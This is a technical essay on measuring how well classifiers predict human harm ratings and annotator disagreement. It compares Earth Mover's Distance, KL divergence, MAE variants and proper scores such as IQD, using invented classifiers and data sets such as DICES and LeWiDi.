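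EMD can be expected to have an advantage over KL divergence, which doesn't account for how far wrong predictions are from the true rating. If everyone rates a text 1, predicted shares of 60%, 30% and 10% for ratings 1, 2 and 3 have the same KL divergence as shares of 60%, 10% and 30%. Their EMDs are 0.5 and 0.7, so training with EMD pushes the model to move probability away from 3 first. Cumulative cross-entropy also accounts for order, by splitting the task into yes-or-no questions such as "is the rating above 1?" and "is it above 2?".

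The table gives each model's rank correlation with the human variance, followed by its mean squared error in predicting that variance.

| Training objective | Offensiveness | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.344 / 0.218 | 0.435 / 0.275 | 0.290 / 2.203 |
| Variance directly | 0.389 / 0.195 | 0.424 / 0.197 | 0.308 / 1.005 |
| EMD | 0.393 / 0.227 | 0.454 / 0.216 | 0.307 / 1.179 |
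| EMD plus error in the mean | 0.386 / 0.206 | 0.445 / 0.197 | 0.303 / 1.087 |
| Cumulative cross-entropy | 0.371 / 0.248 | 0.449 / 0.204 | 0.306 / 1.056 |
| KL divergence | 0.372 / 0.251 | 0.445 / 0.206 | 0.298 / 1.061 |

EMD gave the highest correlation on offensiveness and hate speech, but by very little. On offensiveness it reached 0.393, compared with 0.389 for predicting the variance directly and 0.344 for binary cross-entropy. Squaring the correlations shows that the EMD model's ranks account for about 15% of the variation in human ranks, and the cross-entropy model's for about 12%. Most of the variation is unexplained whichever loss the model uses, and some of it is chance, because the offensive texts had only about four annotators each.

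The case for training with EMD is weaker than the case for testing with it, because EMD compares less favourably with other losses on errors in the size of the variance. On offensiveness, its error was slightly higher than that of binary cross-entropy (0.227 against 0.218). Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that KL divergence suffers from ignoring distances between ratings, especially on the five-point toxicity scale. KL divergence did have a lower correlation than EMD there, but it also had a lower error (1.061 against 1.179).

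One possible cause is the mathematics of the loss. EMD adds up absolute gaps, so the best prediction for a group of texts that the model can't tell apart is the median of their cumulative shares, just as the median is the best guess under MAE. Suppose that 20% of people would rate a certain kind of text 3 and the rest would rate it 1, and that three annotators rate each text. About 51% of these texts will get three 1s, so the median text shows no disagreement, and EMD is lowest when the model predicts that everyone will say 1. KL divergence is lowest when the model predicts the average share of 3s, which is the correct 20%.

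Adding the squared error in the mean rating to the loss would counteract this, and it did reduce the error in variance on all three data sets. Zhang and Çöltekin added the term for a different reason, which was that EMD doesn't directly constrain the mean. But EMD is never smaller than the gap between the means, so it already penalizes a wrong mean to some extent.

Teams in LeWiDi-2025 also matched their training to the evaluation metric. PromotionGo trained its irony model to minimize absolute error because the organizers would score it by Manhattan distance. The team tied for first place, but it also used extra training data and averaged several models, so the choice of loss may not explain the result.

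### Right ratings, wrong people

Different kinds of error can produce the same EMD. In the last section's example, half of the annotators rated a prompt 20 and half rated it 80. Predictions of 40 and 60 shrink the disagreement, predictions of 0 and 100 exaggerate it, and predictions of 40 and 100 keep its size but are 20 points too high. All three have an EMD of 20. To find out which error a model makes, a tester can compare the means and standard deviations of the predictions and ratings for each item. The tester can also subtract the mean from each set of scores before computing EMD, which lowers the third EMD to 0 and leaves the other two at 20.

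EMD also doesn't depend on who gave which rating. The earlier classifier that swapped the ratings of item 2, predicting 3 for A and B and 1 for C and D, has an EMD of 0 and an individual-level MAE of 2. If A and B were men and C and D were women, it would have assigned each group's ratings to the other. A developer who used its predictions to find texts that women consider harmful would miss this one.

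Computing EMD separately for each group reveals that mistake, because the EMD is 2 for the men and 2 for the women. It would still miss a swap between two women's ratings. Dividing the annotators into smaller groups catches more of these errors, and when each group contains one person, per-item EMD becomes individual-level MAE.

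## Four classifiers scored by all three measures

A classifier can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The table gives the predictions of four invented classifiers for the four items, with one number for each annotator.

| Item | Human ratings | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
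| 2 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Classifier A predicts each item's mean rating for everyone. Classifier B has the right spread but gives item 2's ratings to the wrong people. Classifier C predicts 1.5 plus half the person's rating, which halves every difference between ratings and tends to make its predictions too harsh. Classifier D swaps the ratings for items 1 and 4.

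| Classifier | Item-level r | Item-level MAE | Individual-level MAE | Per-item EMD | Pooled EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | -1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Classifier A misses all four ratings of item 2 by one point and gets the other twelve right, so its individual-level MAE is 4/16, or 0.25. Its pooled predictions are four 1s, eight 2s and four 3s, while people gave six 1s, four 2s and six 3s. Matching the human distribution requires moving two of the 2s down a point and two up a point, so the Earth Mover's Distance is also 4/16.

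Classifier B is off by two points on each of the same four ratings, so its individual-level MAE is 8/16. Its EMD is 0 because it predicts two 1s and two 3s for item 2, which matches the distribution of the human ratings.

Classifier C is one point too high on the six ratings of 1, half a point too high on the four 2s, and correct on the six 3s. Its average error is therefore 8/16. Because it is never too low, its errors cannot cancel, and all four error columns have the same value.

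### Why the errors come in a fixed order

Every row follows the ordering given in the last section, with item-level MAE no larger than per-item EMD, and per-item EMD no larger than individual-level MAE. To see why, take one item with predictions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and ratings $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the same $n$ annotators. A transport plan moves a share $f_{kl}$ of the predictions from $k$ to $l$. Any plan that turns the predictions into the ratings also turns the predicted mean into the human mean, so

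$$|\bar{y}-\bar{x}| = \Big|\sum_{k,l} f_{kl}\,(l-k)\Big| \le \sum_{k,l} f_{kl}\,|l-k|$$

Moves in opposite directions cancel in the middle expression, but both add to the total on the right. The inequality holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest total, which is the EMD. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, proved this and used it to speed up searches of 20,000 photographs. Comparing two pictures' average colours is quick, and if the averages are far apart, the EMD must be large too, so their program could skip the full calculation.

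The other half of the ordering comes from the plan that moves each person's prediction to that same person's rating. This plan moves a share of $1/n$ over a distance of $|x_j-y_j|$ for each person, so share times distance, summed over people, is the item's individual-level MAE. EMD is the smallest such sum over all plans, so it cannot exceed this MAE. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) lists as a standard fact about EMD the general rule that any way of pairing two distributions gives an upper limit on the distance between them. Averaging both limits over items gives the ordering.

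The upper limit is guaranteed only when the predictions and the ratings cover the same annotators and weight them equally. Suppose a tester has ratings of item 2 only from the two people who gave it a 1, but compares them with correct predictions for all four. The individual-level MAE for those two people is then 0, but the EMD is 1.

Items must also carry equal weight. Suppose two annotators rate one text and eight rate another, and all ten give a rating of 1. If a classifier predicts 2 for both annotators of the first text and 1 for all eight of the second, the MAE averaged over the ten ratings is 0.2, but the EMD averaged over the two texts is 0.5. Leonardelli and colleagues avoided this mismatch in the LeWiDi competition by averaging individual errors within each item first. The full DICES ratings don't have this problem, because every annotator rated every conversation.

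The ordering also helps to check whether two published figures describe the same predictions. In LeWiDi's paraphrase task, the team twinhter had an individual error of 8% of a ten-point range, or 0.8 points, but an EMD of 0.983. No single set of predictions could produce both figures. Teams submitted distributions and individual ratings separately, so the two submissions could differ.

For a similar reason, pooled EMD cannot exceed per-item EMD when every item has the same number of ratings. Each item has a plan that turns its predictions into its human ratings by moving them the shortest total distance. Together, these plans turn all the predictions into all the human ratings, and the average distance moved equals the per-item EMD. Pooling also allows predictions for one item to be matched with human ratings of another, which may shorten the distance. For Classifier D, the item-by-item plans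 move four 3s down two points and four 1s up two points. After pooling, the 3s it predicted for item 1 match the 3s that people gave item 4, and nothing has to move. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) proves a more general version in the same way, by combining the plans.

Pooled EMD can be larger or smaller than item-level MAE. It is larger for Classifier A and smaller for Classifier D.

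### What the gaps between the measures reveal

Because of the ordering, a tester can split individual-level MAE into three parts, none of them negative.

| Classifier | Item-level MAE | Per-item EMD minus item-level MAE | Individual-level MAE minus per-item EMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the error that could be removed by reassigning each item's predictions among its annotators. For Classifier B, this is all of the error. The value is 0 for Classifier A because it gives everyone the same score, so reassigning predictions changes nothing. It is also 0 for Classifier C on item 2, because the higher predictions already go to the people who gave higher ratings.

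The middle column reflects Classifier A's missing disagreement but not Classifier C's halved spread. EMD equals the gap between the means whenever all the predictions that need to move go in the same direction, and Classifier C's only need to move down. Subtracting each distribution's mean before computing EMD reveals the difference in spread, giving Classifier C an EMD of 0.5 on item 2.

A formula from 1957 by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, which *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) recounts, isolates the contribution of the pairing. It uses squared gaps instead of absolute ones. For one item, let $s_x$ and $s_y$ be the standard deviations of the predictions and the ratings, and $r$ their correlation across annotators. Then

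$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j-y_j)^2 = (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 + s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2\,r\,s_x s_y$$

In the formula, only $r$ depends on which person receives which prediction. On item 2, Classifier B has the right mean, both standard deviations are 1, and $r$ is -1. The formula gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is the square of 2 because each prediction is off by two points. The best pairing would raise $r$ to 1 and reduce the total to 0. For Classifier A, $s_x$ is 0, so the last term is 0 and the total is 1 for every pairing.

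A classifier with no information about individuals can also have a gap between per-item EMD and individual-level MAE if its predictions vary, so a gap alone does not prove that a classifier has swapped people's opinions. The tester can estimate how large the gap would be without such information by randomly shuffling each item's predictions among its annotators. For item 2, shuffling two 1s and two 3s gives an average error of one point per rating, which makes the individual-level MAE over all four items 0.25. Classifier B's MAE is 0.5, twice that, so it is worse than chance at matching opinions to people.

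### Conflicting rankings

Classifier A has lower individual error than Classifier B but higher EMD. Item-level r and item-level MAE are the same for both classifiers because both get every item's mean right.

Similar conflicts occur with real systems. On LeWiDi's irony data, the individual predictions of the team BoN Appetite were wrong 41.4% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that gave every text the most common label. Yet the team's distributions were closer to the human ones, with an average Manhattan distance of 0.466 against the baseline's 0.518. With yes-or-no labels, the error rate equals individual-level MAE, and Manhattan distance gives the same ranking of models as EMD.

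On sarcasm, the most-frequent baseline tied with twinhter and BoN Appetite on individual error, at 23.9% of the scale, but its EMD was far higher.

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict human behaviour, found larger reversals. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked 3rd at predicting individuals but 9th at predicting distributions, and GPT 5.6 Sol ranked 4th and 11th. Centaur-70B, a model built to predict behaviour, ranked 18th on individuals and 2nd on distributions. The general-purpose models tended to underestimate how much people's answers varied, although the leading ones predicted the average answer more accurately, a pattern roughly like Classifier A's.

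To identify how a model's predictions differ from the human answers, *BehaviorBench* divides the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the answers. It also measures the gap between the two means in units of the human standard deviation. On item 2, the ratio of standard deviations is 0 for Classifier A, 1 for Classifier B and 0.5 for Classifier C. The gap in means is 0 for Classifiers A and B and 0.5 for Classifier C. The two statistics therefore distinguish Classifier A, which loses all the disagreement, from Classifier C, which reduces it and also shifts the scores.

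Classifier B would get a perfect result on all three measures that Xu and colleagues use to compare familiar and new annotators (item-level r, item-level MAE and EMD), although it is as wrong as possible about everyone's view of item 2. The individual-level MAE in their main results would reveal this error. A tester who can report only a few figures should include one that compares each prediction with the rating of the person it was for.

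### One decision for everybody

Classifiers A and B are equally good for a platform that uses the average rating to decide whether to block a text for all users or show it to all of them. Item-level r and item-level MAE are the right measures in this case, and it doesn't matter that they fail to distinguish A from B.

Classifier C looks worse than Classifiers A and B on item-level MAE, but doubling each of its predictions and subtracting 3 recovers every human rating exactly. Its r is 1 on both individual ratings and averages. On individual ratings, Classifier A's r is 0.82 and Classifier B's is 0.33. This kind of rescaling could not add the disagreement missing from Classifier A's predictions, so a developer with some human ratings to calibrate against might sensibly choose Classifier C, even though it has the highest EMD of the three.

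### A filter tuned to each user

Some platforms might instead hide a text only from the people who would find it harmful. For that purpose, individual-level MAE matters more than EMD, because the filter has to predict each person's opinion accurately.

Suppose the filter hides a text from anyone whose predicted rating is at least 2.5. Classifier A would show item 2 to everybody, including the two people who find it harmful, so two of its 16 decisions would be wrong. Despite its EMD of 0, classifier B would make four wrong decisions, because it would hide item 2 from the two people who don't mind it and show it to the two who do.

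A filter that ignores individual differences can score well even on individual-level MAE, because predicting the majority's view is right for most people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) predicts a person's judgements from examples of their earlier ones, and uses a more demanding test that measures how often the predictions are right on items where that person disagrees with the consensus. A predictor that always gives the consensus scores 0 on these items by definition.

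In the two results reported, the system departed from the consensus 11.7 and 14.7 percentage points more often when the person disagreed with the group than when the person agreed. With three labels, ruling out the consensus leaves two, and the system chose correctly between them 61.7% and 63.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These gains are modest, but EMD cannot measure them, because a classifier that assigned the minority's ratings to people at random could have an EMD of 0 while departing from the consensus, on average, no more often for people who disagreed with it than for people who agreed.

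### The share of people who would object

A developer who wants to know how many people would call a text harmful doesn't need to know which people they are. Half of the annotators rated item 2 as a 3. Classifier B predicts that half would, and Classifier A predicts that nobody would. For this purpose, per-item EMD correctly ranks B above A, while individual-level MAE wrongly ranks A above B.

EMD also limits the error in the estimated share of people who would call a text harmful. When a classifier outputs whole ratings on the three-point scale, EMD is the error in the share of 1s plus the error in the share of 3s. If its EMD on a text is 0.1, its estimate of the share who would rate that text 3, or harmful, is therefore off by at most ten percentage points. The limit does not apply to decimal predictions, because a prediction of 2.9 is close to 3 but doesn't count as a 3.

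*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) measured errors of this kind, though not for harm ratings. For each scenario, it compared the share of people who favoured an action with the share of a model's answers that did. With two possible answers, that difference is the EMD. The gaps were largest where people were divided. Even when people split about evenly, a model's repeated answers agreed more than 91% of the time on average. A model that gives one answer 91% of the time when people split 50/50 has a gap of 0.41. The paper does not argue that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the range of public opinion. A developer could reasonably want a model to give consistent advice and still estimate how people's views vary.

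Social scientists who simulate experiments have a similar reason to prefer EMD, since they compare groups of people. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) gives the example of ten men of the same age, of whom five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. According to the paper, always predicting 1 improves accuracy but misrepresents the group. Accuracy does improve if it is measured by MAE, which is 0.8 for the constant answer and 0.92 for answers drawn at random in the group's proportions. But the constant answer is an exact match only 20% of the time, compared with 38% for the random answers. The EMD is 0.8 for the constant answer and approaches 0 for the random answers in a large group.

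Errors on individuals may also reflect missing information about them. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) tested language models on survey answers, including votes in the 2016 US election. The people who were hardest to predict had often voted against what their other characteristics would suggest, and no model given only those characteristics could be expected to predict their votes correctly. The study therefore also used EMD to compare the distributions of answers within subgroups. Asking a model to state a probability for each answer worked well on EMD, and so did two methods that produced a single answer per person. A classifier can estimate the share of people who would object without outputting a distribution, as long as its predictions for individuals vary in the same proportions as people's actual answers.

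To estimate how many people would object to a single text, the developer needs per-item EMD. Pooled EMD is enough for estimating the total number of objections across all texts. Classifier D gets that total right, with six "harmful" ratings out of 16, but it predicts that everyone would object to item 1, which no one rated harmful, and that no one would object to item 4, which everyone rated harmful.

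## Few raters and inconsistent raters: noise in the human target

Per-item EMD compares a prediction with the ratings a text happened to receive. Most data sets have only a few ratings per text, and so few raters rarely split in the same proportions as the population they come from. Even a prediction that matches the population exactly will therefore usually have a positive EMD, and a prediction that contains no disagreement can have a lower one.

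### The EMD of a perfect prediction

Suppose again that 60% of a population would rate a text 1 and 40% would rate it 3. A tester asks $n$ people at random, and $m$ of them answer 3. If a classifier predicts that a share $q$ will answer 3 and the rest 1, the cumulative shares differ by $|m/n-q|$ at both boundaries of the three-point scale, so

$$\text{EMD} = 2\left|\frac{m}{n}-q\right|$$

The correct prediction is $q=0.4$. With one rater, $m/n$ is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, so the expected EMD is $2(0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6)=0.96$. With three raters, $m/n$ can take four values.

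| Raters who answer 3 | Probability | EMD of the true distribution | EMD of "1 for everyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.216 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Expected value | | 0.46 | 0.80 |

For larger groups, the expected EMD of the true distribution is about $0.78/\sqrt{n}$. The EMD of "1 for everyone" is $2m/n$. The expected value of $m/n$ is 0.4, so the expected EMD of "1 for everyone" is 0.80 for any group size.

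| Raters per text | True distribution | 1 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 123 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

With one rater, the collapsed prediction scores better than the true distribution. With two, the true distribution scores better for this text, but not for texts with a smaller minority. When people choose between two ratings, predicting the majority's rating for everyone scores better than the true distribution whenever the probability that all $n$ raters give that rating is above 50%. With three raters, this happens if the minority is smaller than about 21% of the population. The limit falls to 13% with five raters and 0.6% with 123.

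Less extreme distortions can also lower the expected EMD. As with EMD as a training loss, the best prediction is the median of the shares that the tester might observe. For the 60/40 text and three raters, the median is one third. Predicting it gives an expected EMD of 0.42, compared with 0.46 for predicting the true 40%. The distortion can exaggerate disagreement too. If 25% of people would answer 3, the best prediction with three raters is again one third.

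Testing on more texts does not remove the error that comes from having few raters, because EMD is never negative and its errors cannot cancel. A larger test only gives a more precise estimate of an average that is too high. It is therefore risky to compare EMD across data sets with different numbers of raters. In the toxicity data that Zhang and Çöltekin used, most comments have five ratings, while each DICES conversation has 123. A classifier that knew the true distribution of opinion on a 60/40 text would have an EMD nearly five times as high with five raters as with 123.

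The problem is smaller for a classifier that predicts what particular people will say. In LeWiDi's paraphrase task, a system that predicted all four annotators correctly would have an EMD of 0. The values above apply when the classifier estimates the opinion of a population and the raters are only a sample of it.

### Scores that the truth always wins

Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster can expect the best result by reporting the true distribution. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, extended this idea to comparisons between a predicted distribution and a sample of observations. Let $G$ be the true distribution, $\hat{G}_n$ the distribution of $n$ observations from it, and $F$ any prediction. A distance $d$ is proper for samples of size $n$ if

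$$\operatorname{E}\,d(G,\hat{G}_n) \le \operatorname{E}\,d(F,\hat{G}_n)$$

for every possible $F$ and $G$. EMD fails this test. In their example, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there is one observation. The true distribution has an expected EMD of 1/3, but a prediction that the value will be exactly 1/2 has an expected EMD of 1/4. In simulations, a prediction consisting of $n$ equally spaced points beat the true distribution for samples of up to 25. They conclude that EMD seems to encourage models with too little spread. It does become proper as the sample grows without limit, which is why the fault nearly disappears with 123 raters.

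The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) corrects the fault for a single observation $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\operatorname{E}|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{E}|X-X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the prediction. The first term is the EMD between the prediction and the single rating. The second subtracts half the average difference between two draws, so a prediction with more spread gets a larger reduction. For the 60/40 text, the true distribution has an average first term of 0.96. Two draws from it also differ by 0.96 on average, so its expected CRPS is $0.96-0.48=0.48$. "1 for everyone" has no spread, so its expected CRPS remains 0.80.

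For several raters, the corresponding measure is the integrated quadratic distance, which squares the cumulative gaps that EMD adds up:

$$\text{IQD}=\Delta\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(F_{\text{human}}(k)-F_{\text{pred}}(k)\big)^2$$

For the 60/40 text, its expected value is

$$2(0.4-q)^2+\frac{0.48}{n}$$

The second term is sampling noise. It is the same for every prediction, so it cannot change which one wins.

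| Raters per text | IQD of the true distribution | IQD of "1 for everyone" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 123 | 0.004 | 0.32 |

A tester can also estimate the noise and subtract it. The estimate is $\Delta$ times the sum of $h_k(1-h_k)/(n-1)$ over the boundaries of the scale, where $h_k$ is the observed share of ratings at or below $k$. This makes data sets with different numbers of raters easier to compare, but it requires at least two ratings of each text.

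Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend the integrated quadratic distance for numerical data. KL divergence is also proper, but it ignores the order of ratings. Manhattan distance does not avoid EMD's problem, because with yes-or-no labels it favours the same predictions.

EMD is still easier to interpret than the integrated quadratic distance (IQD). An EMD of 0.2 means that ratings have to move 0.2 points on average, while an IQD of 0.2 has no simple interpretation. With DICES's 123 raters, either measure works. With three to five raters, a tester should rank classifiers by IQD and also report EMD, with some indication of how low EMD could have been.

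### A human baseline and equal numbers of raters

The tester can get such an indication by randomly dividing each text's raters into two halves and computing the EMD between them. The tester then computes the classifier's EMD against one of those halves, so that the classifier and the human baseline are measured against the same target. Averaging the results over many random splits reduces the effect of chance in any one split.

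Similarly, in the climate study, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues compared 15 climate models with two reconstructions of past temperatures in Europe. The reconstructions differed from each other, and the researchers treated that difference as the smallest a model could reasonably achieve. Three models reached it.

For harm ratings, though, a classifier can do better than the human baseline, because half of the raters give only a noisy estimate of opinion and a classifier can learn from thousands of other ratings. On the 60/40 text, the expected EMD between two halves of the DICES raters would be about 0.14. The true distribution would have an expected EMD of about 0.10 from one half and 0.07 from all 123 raters. A classifier that equals the human baseline predicts the ratings as well as about 60 new people would.

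The number of raters should also be the same in every comparison. DICES has 56 annotators from Generation Z and 31 from Generation X or older. If both groups split 60/40 over a text and a classifier predicted exactly that, its expected EMD would be 0.10 for the younger group and 0.14 for the older one. A tester might wrongly conclude that the classifier serves older people worse. To avoid this, the tester can draw 31 of the younger annotators at random, compute the EMD, and average over many draws. If two data sets have different numbers of raters per text, the tester can sample the larger number down to the smaller in the same way.

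### Resampling items and raters

A tester also needs to know whether a difference between two classifiers would persist with other texts and other people, which resampling can estimate. For data like DICES, in which everybody rated everything, the tester draws 350 conversations at random from the 350 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester draws 123 annotators in the same way, keeps every rating they gave to the chosen conversations, and computes both classifiers' scores on the new data set. The tester repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If one classifier scores better in nearly all of the repetitions, its advantage probably isn't due to the particular conversations and annotators in the original data set.

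Drawing whole annotators rather than individual ratings matters because ratings by the same person are not independent. A strict annotator is strict about many conversations, so 43,050 ratings from 123 people contain much less information than 43,050 ratings each from a different person. Prabhakaran and colleagues accounted for this when they tested demographic groups. They shuffled demographic profiles among the annotators, kept each person's ratings together, and counted how often a random group looked as distinctive as the real one.

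Resampled EMDs are also too high, because drawing raters again adds a second round of noise. The expected EMD of a perfect prediction on the 60/40 text rises from 0.07 to about 0.10. Resampled EMDs are therefore better for comparing two classifiers on the same draws than for estimating either classifier's EMD.

### How many raters a comparison needs

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used resampling to study how many items and raters a tester needs. Its data came from DICES-350, from the toxicity comments used for *Jury Learning*, and from D3code, a set of 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

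Each simulated test drew items and raters from the real data to form a human reference group. It drew raters again for the same items to form model A, which was therefore as good as a second group of people. Model B was formed the same way, except that between 10% and 40% of its responses were altered at random. A reliable test should find A better than B. The simulations used total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 100 raters per item, to find the smallest budget at which the difference was statistically significant.

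They compared eight measures. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score depend only on each item's most common label. The other four compare distributions of labels, and include KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance but not EMD. The measure they call MAE is the average gap between two distributions in the share of each label, so it is closer to Manhattan distance than to an error in rating points.

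The table gives results with 30% of model B's responses altered. For each measure, it lists the smallest sufficient budget and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Measure | DICES: ratings | DICES: raters per item | Toxicity: ratings | Toxicity: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Gap in label shares ("MAE") | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
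| KL divergence | 2,500 | 100 | 2,500 | 40 |
| F1 score | 2,500 | 40 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 5,000 | 40 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Precision | never significant | – | 2,500 | 1 |

On DICES, the best use of 1,000 ratings was to have 100 people rate each of ten conversations. When only 20% of the responses were altered, detecting the difference with Jensen-Shannon distance took 2,500 ratings, again with 100 raters per conversation; with accuracy, no number of ratings tested was enough. EMD also compares distributions, so it would probably need many raters per item.

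An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough, with more than ten raters per item, but it treated the ratings of different items as independent. When Pandita and colleagues made a similar assumption here, the tests again looked more certain than they should have. For Jensen-Shannon distance on DICES, the best number of raters per conversation fell from 100 to 40. On the toxicity data, accuracy seemed to need only 500 ratings, a fifth of the number it needed when the simulation accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments.

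A hundred raters per item gave the clearest result, but that does not make it the minimum. It was also the largest number the researchers tried, so the best number could be higher. The toxicity results for 10 or more raters are less reliable, because most comments have only five and the simulation had to count the same people repeatedly. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results resembled those for toxicity, so the number of available raters may explain some of the difference between the two data sets. Model B's errors were also spread at random. A test of ten conversations might miss a classifier that loses disagreement only on certain subjects, such as religion, however many people rated each conversation.

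### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Adding raters reduces sampling noise but does not remove raters' mistakes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide the causes of disagreement into three kinds. Operational failures are mistakes in understanding or carrying out the task. Policy ambiguity means the instructions allow more than one reading. Value pluralism means people hold different views of what is harmful.

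They looked for all three in DICES-350. First, they had language models list concepts, such as "the chatbot changes the subject", and mark which ones applied to each conversation. They then fitted a simple set of rules to each annotator's ratings. A rule might classify a conversation as unsafe if the user makes false claims and the chatbot is kind about them. Finally, they compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels.

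Some annotators rated conversations as unsafe when only the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues class this as an operational failure. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark instead of rejecting it, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the instructions did not make this clear, so these are cases of ambiguity.

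To study differences in values, researchers fitted rules to the majority ratings of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly, then brought up Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

The three kinds call for different responses. A developer can train annotators to avoid mistakes and rewrite an ambiguous policy, but has to decide how to accommodate different values. The kinds are hard to separate, however, because clarifying a policy often involves a choice between values, as Oesterling and colleagues point out. Even their clearest example of a mistake could instead reflect an annotator's sincere belief that a chatbot should not go along with a harmful user. Their method also passed its main checks on language models acting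 as annotators, whose ratings may follow simple rules more closely than people's do. The examples make it likely that all three kinds occur in DICES, but they don't show how much of the disagreement each causes.

EMD rewards a classifier for reproducing all of them because it compares predictions with the recorded ratings. Suppose 80% of annotators think a chatbot's reply is harmless and 20% think it is harmful. A quarter of the first group misread the task and rate the user's message instead, which they find harmful. The recorded ratings are 60% 1s and 40% 3s. A classifier that correctly predicts people's opinion of the reply has an EMD of 0.4, while one that has also learned the misreading has an EMD of 0. A proper score has the same weakness because it rewards predicting the true distribution of ratings, not of considered opinions.

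Raters also add noise by using the same scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, note that some people use only the ends of a scale while others give mostly the same few scores. Two people who consider an image equally harmful may therefore rate it differently. The paper proposes checking whether a rater gives higher scores to the items that trained raters, or the rest of the crowd, also consider unsafe. This check can distinguish a rater who uses the scale in an unusual but orderly way from one whose scores bear little relation to severity. However, it would also give a low score to a rater who disagrees with everyone else about what is severe.

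### Attempts to take the errors out

One approach is to have annotators review their disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set on toxicity in context, annotators rechecked their labels with access to one another's choices, corrected errors and marked the likely cause of each remaining disagreement. One category was for disagreements that followed from an earlier one, as when two people who disagree about whether a comment is toxic also give different answers about what it implies. Many cases were hard to categorize because the questions depended on one another. Seeing other people's answers may also lead annotators to give up a minority view they sincerely held.

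Researchers can try to do the same with a statistical model instead of the annotators. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) assumes that each annotator reports the real signal most of the time and otherwise gives an answer drawn from a fixed noise distribution. The model estimates each annotator's error rate from their answers across many items. The study does not treat the cleaned data as the truth. It reports results with and without the correction, because removing noise could raise or lower the best score a predictor could achieve, depending on the estimator.

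### Consistency across similar prompts

Raters who hold a settled opinion should give similar answers to similar questions. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test the kind of ratings that companies train chatbots on in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One of their data sets was PluriHarms, whose harm ratings run from 0 to 100.

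Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs, with 673 cases in which one person had rated both prompts. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of these cases. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs.

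The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. In 70.8% of those cases, the ratings were within 15 points, and in 16.7% they differed by more than 30, enough to move a prompt from mildly to seriously harmful. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. There were only three pairs, so the rate of such large gaps could be quite different for other prompts.

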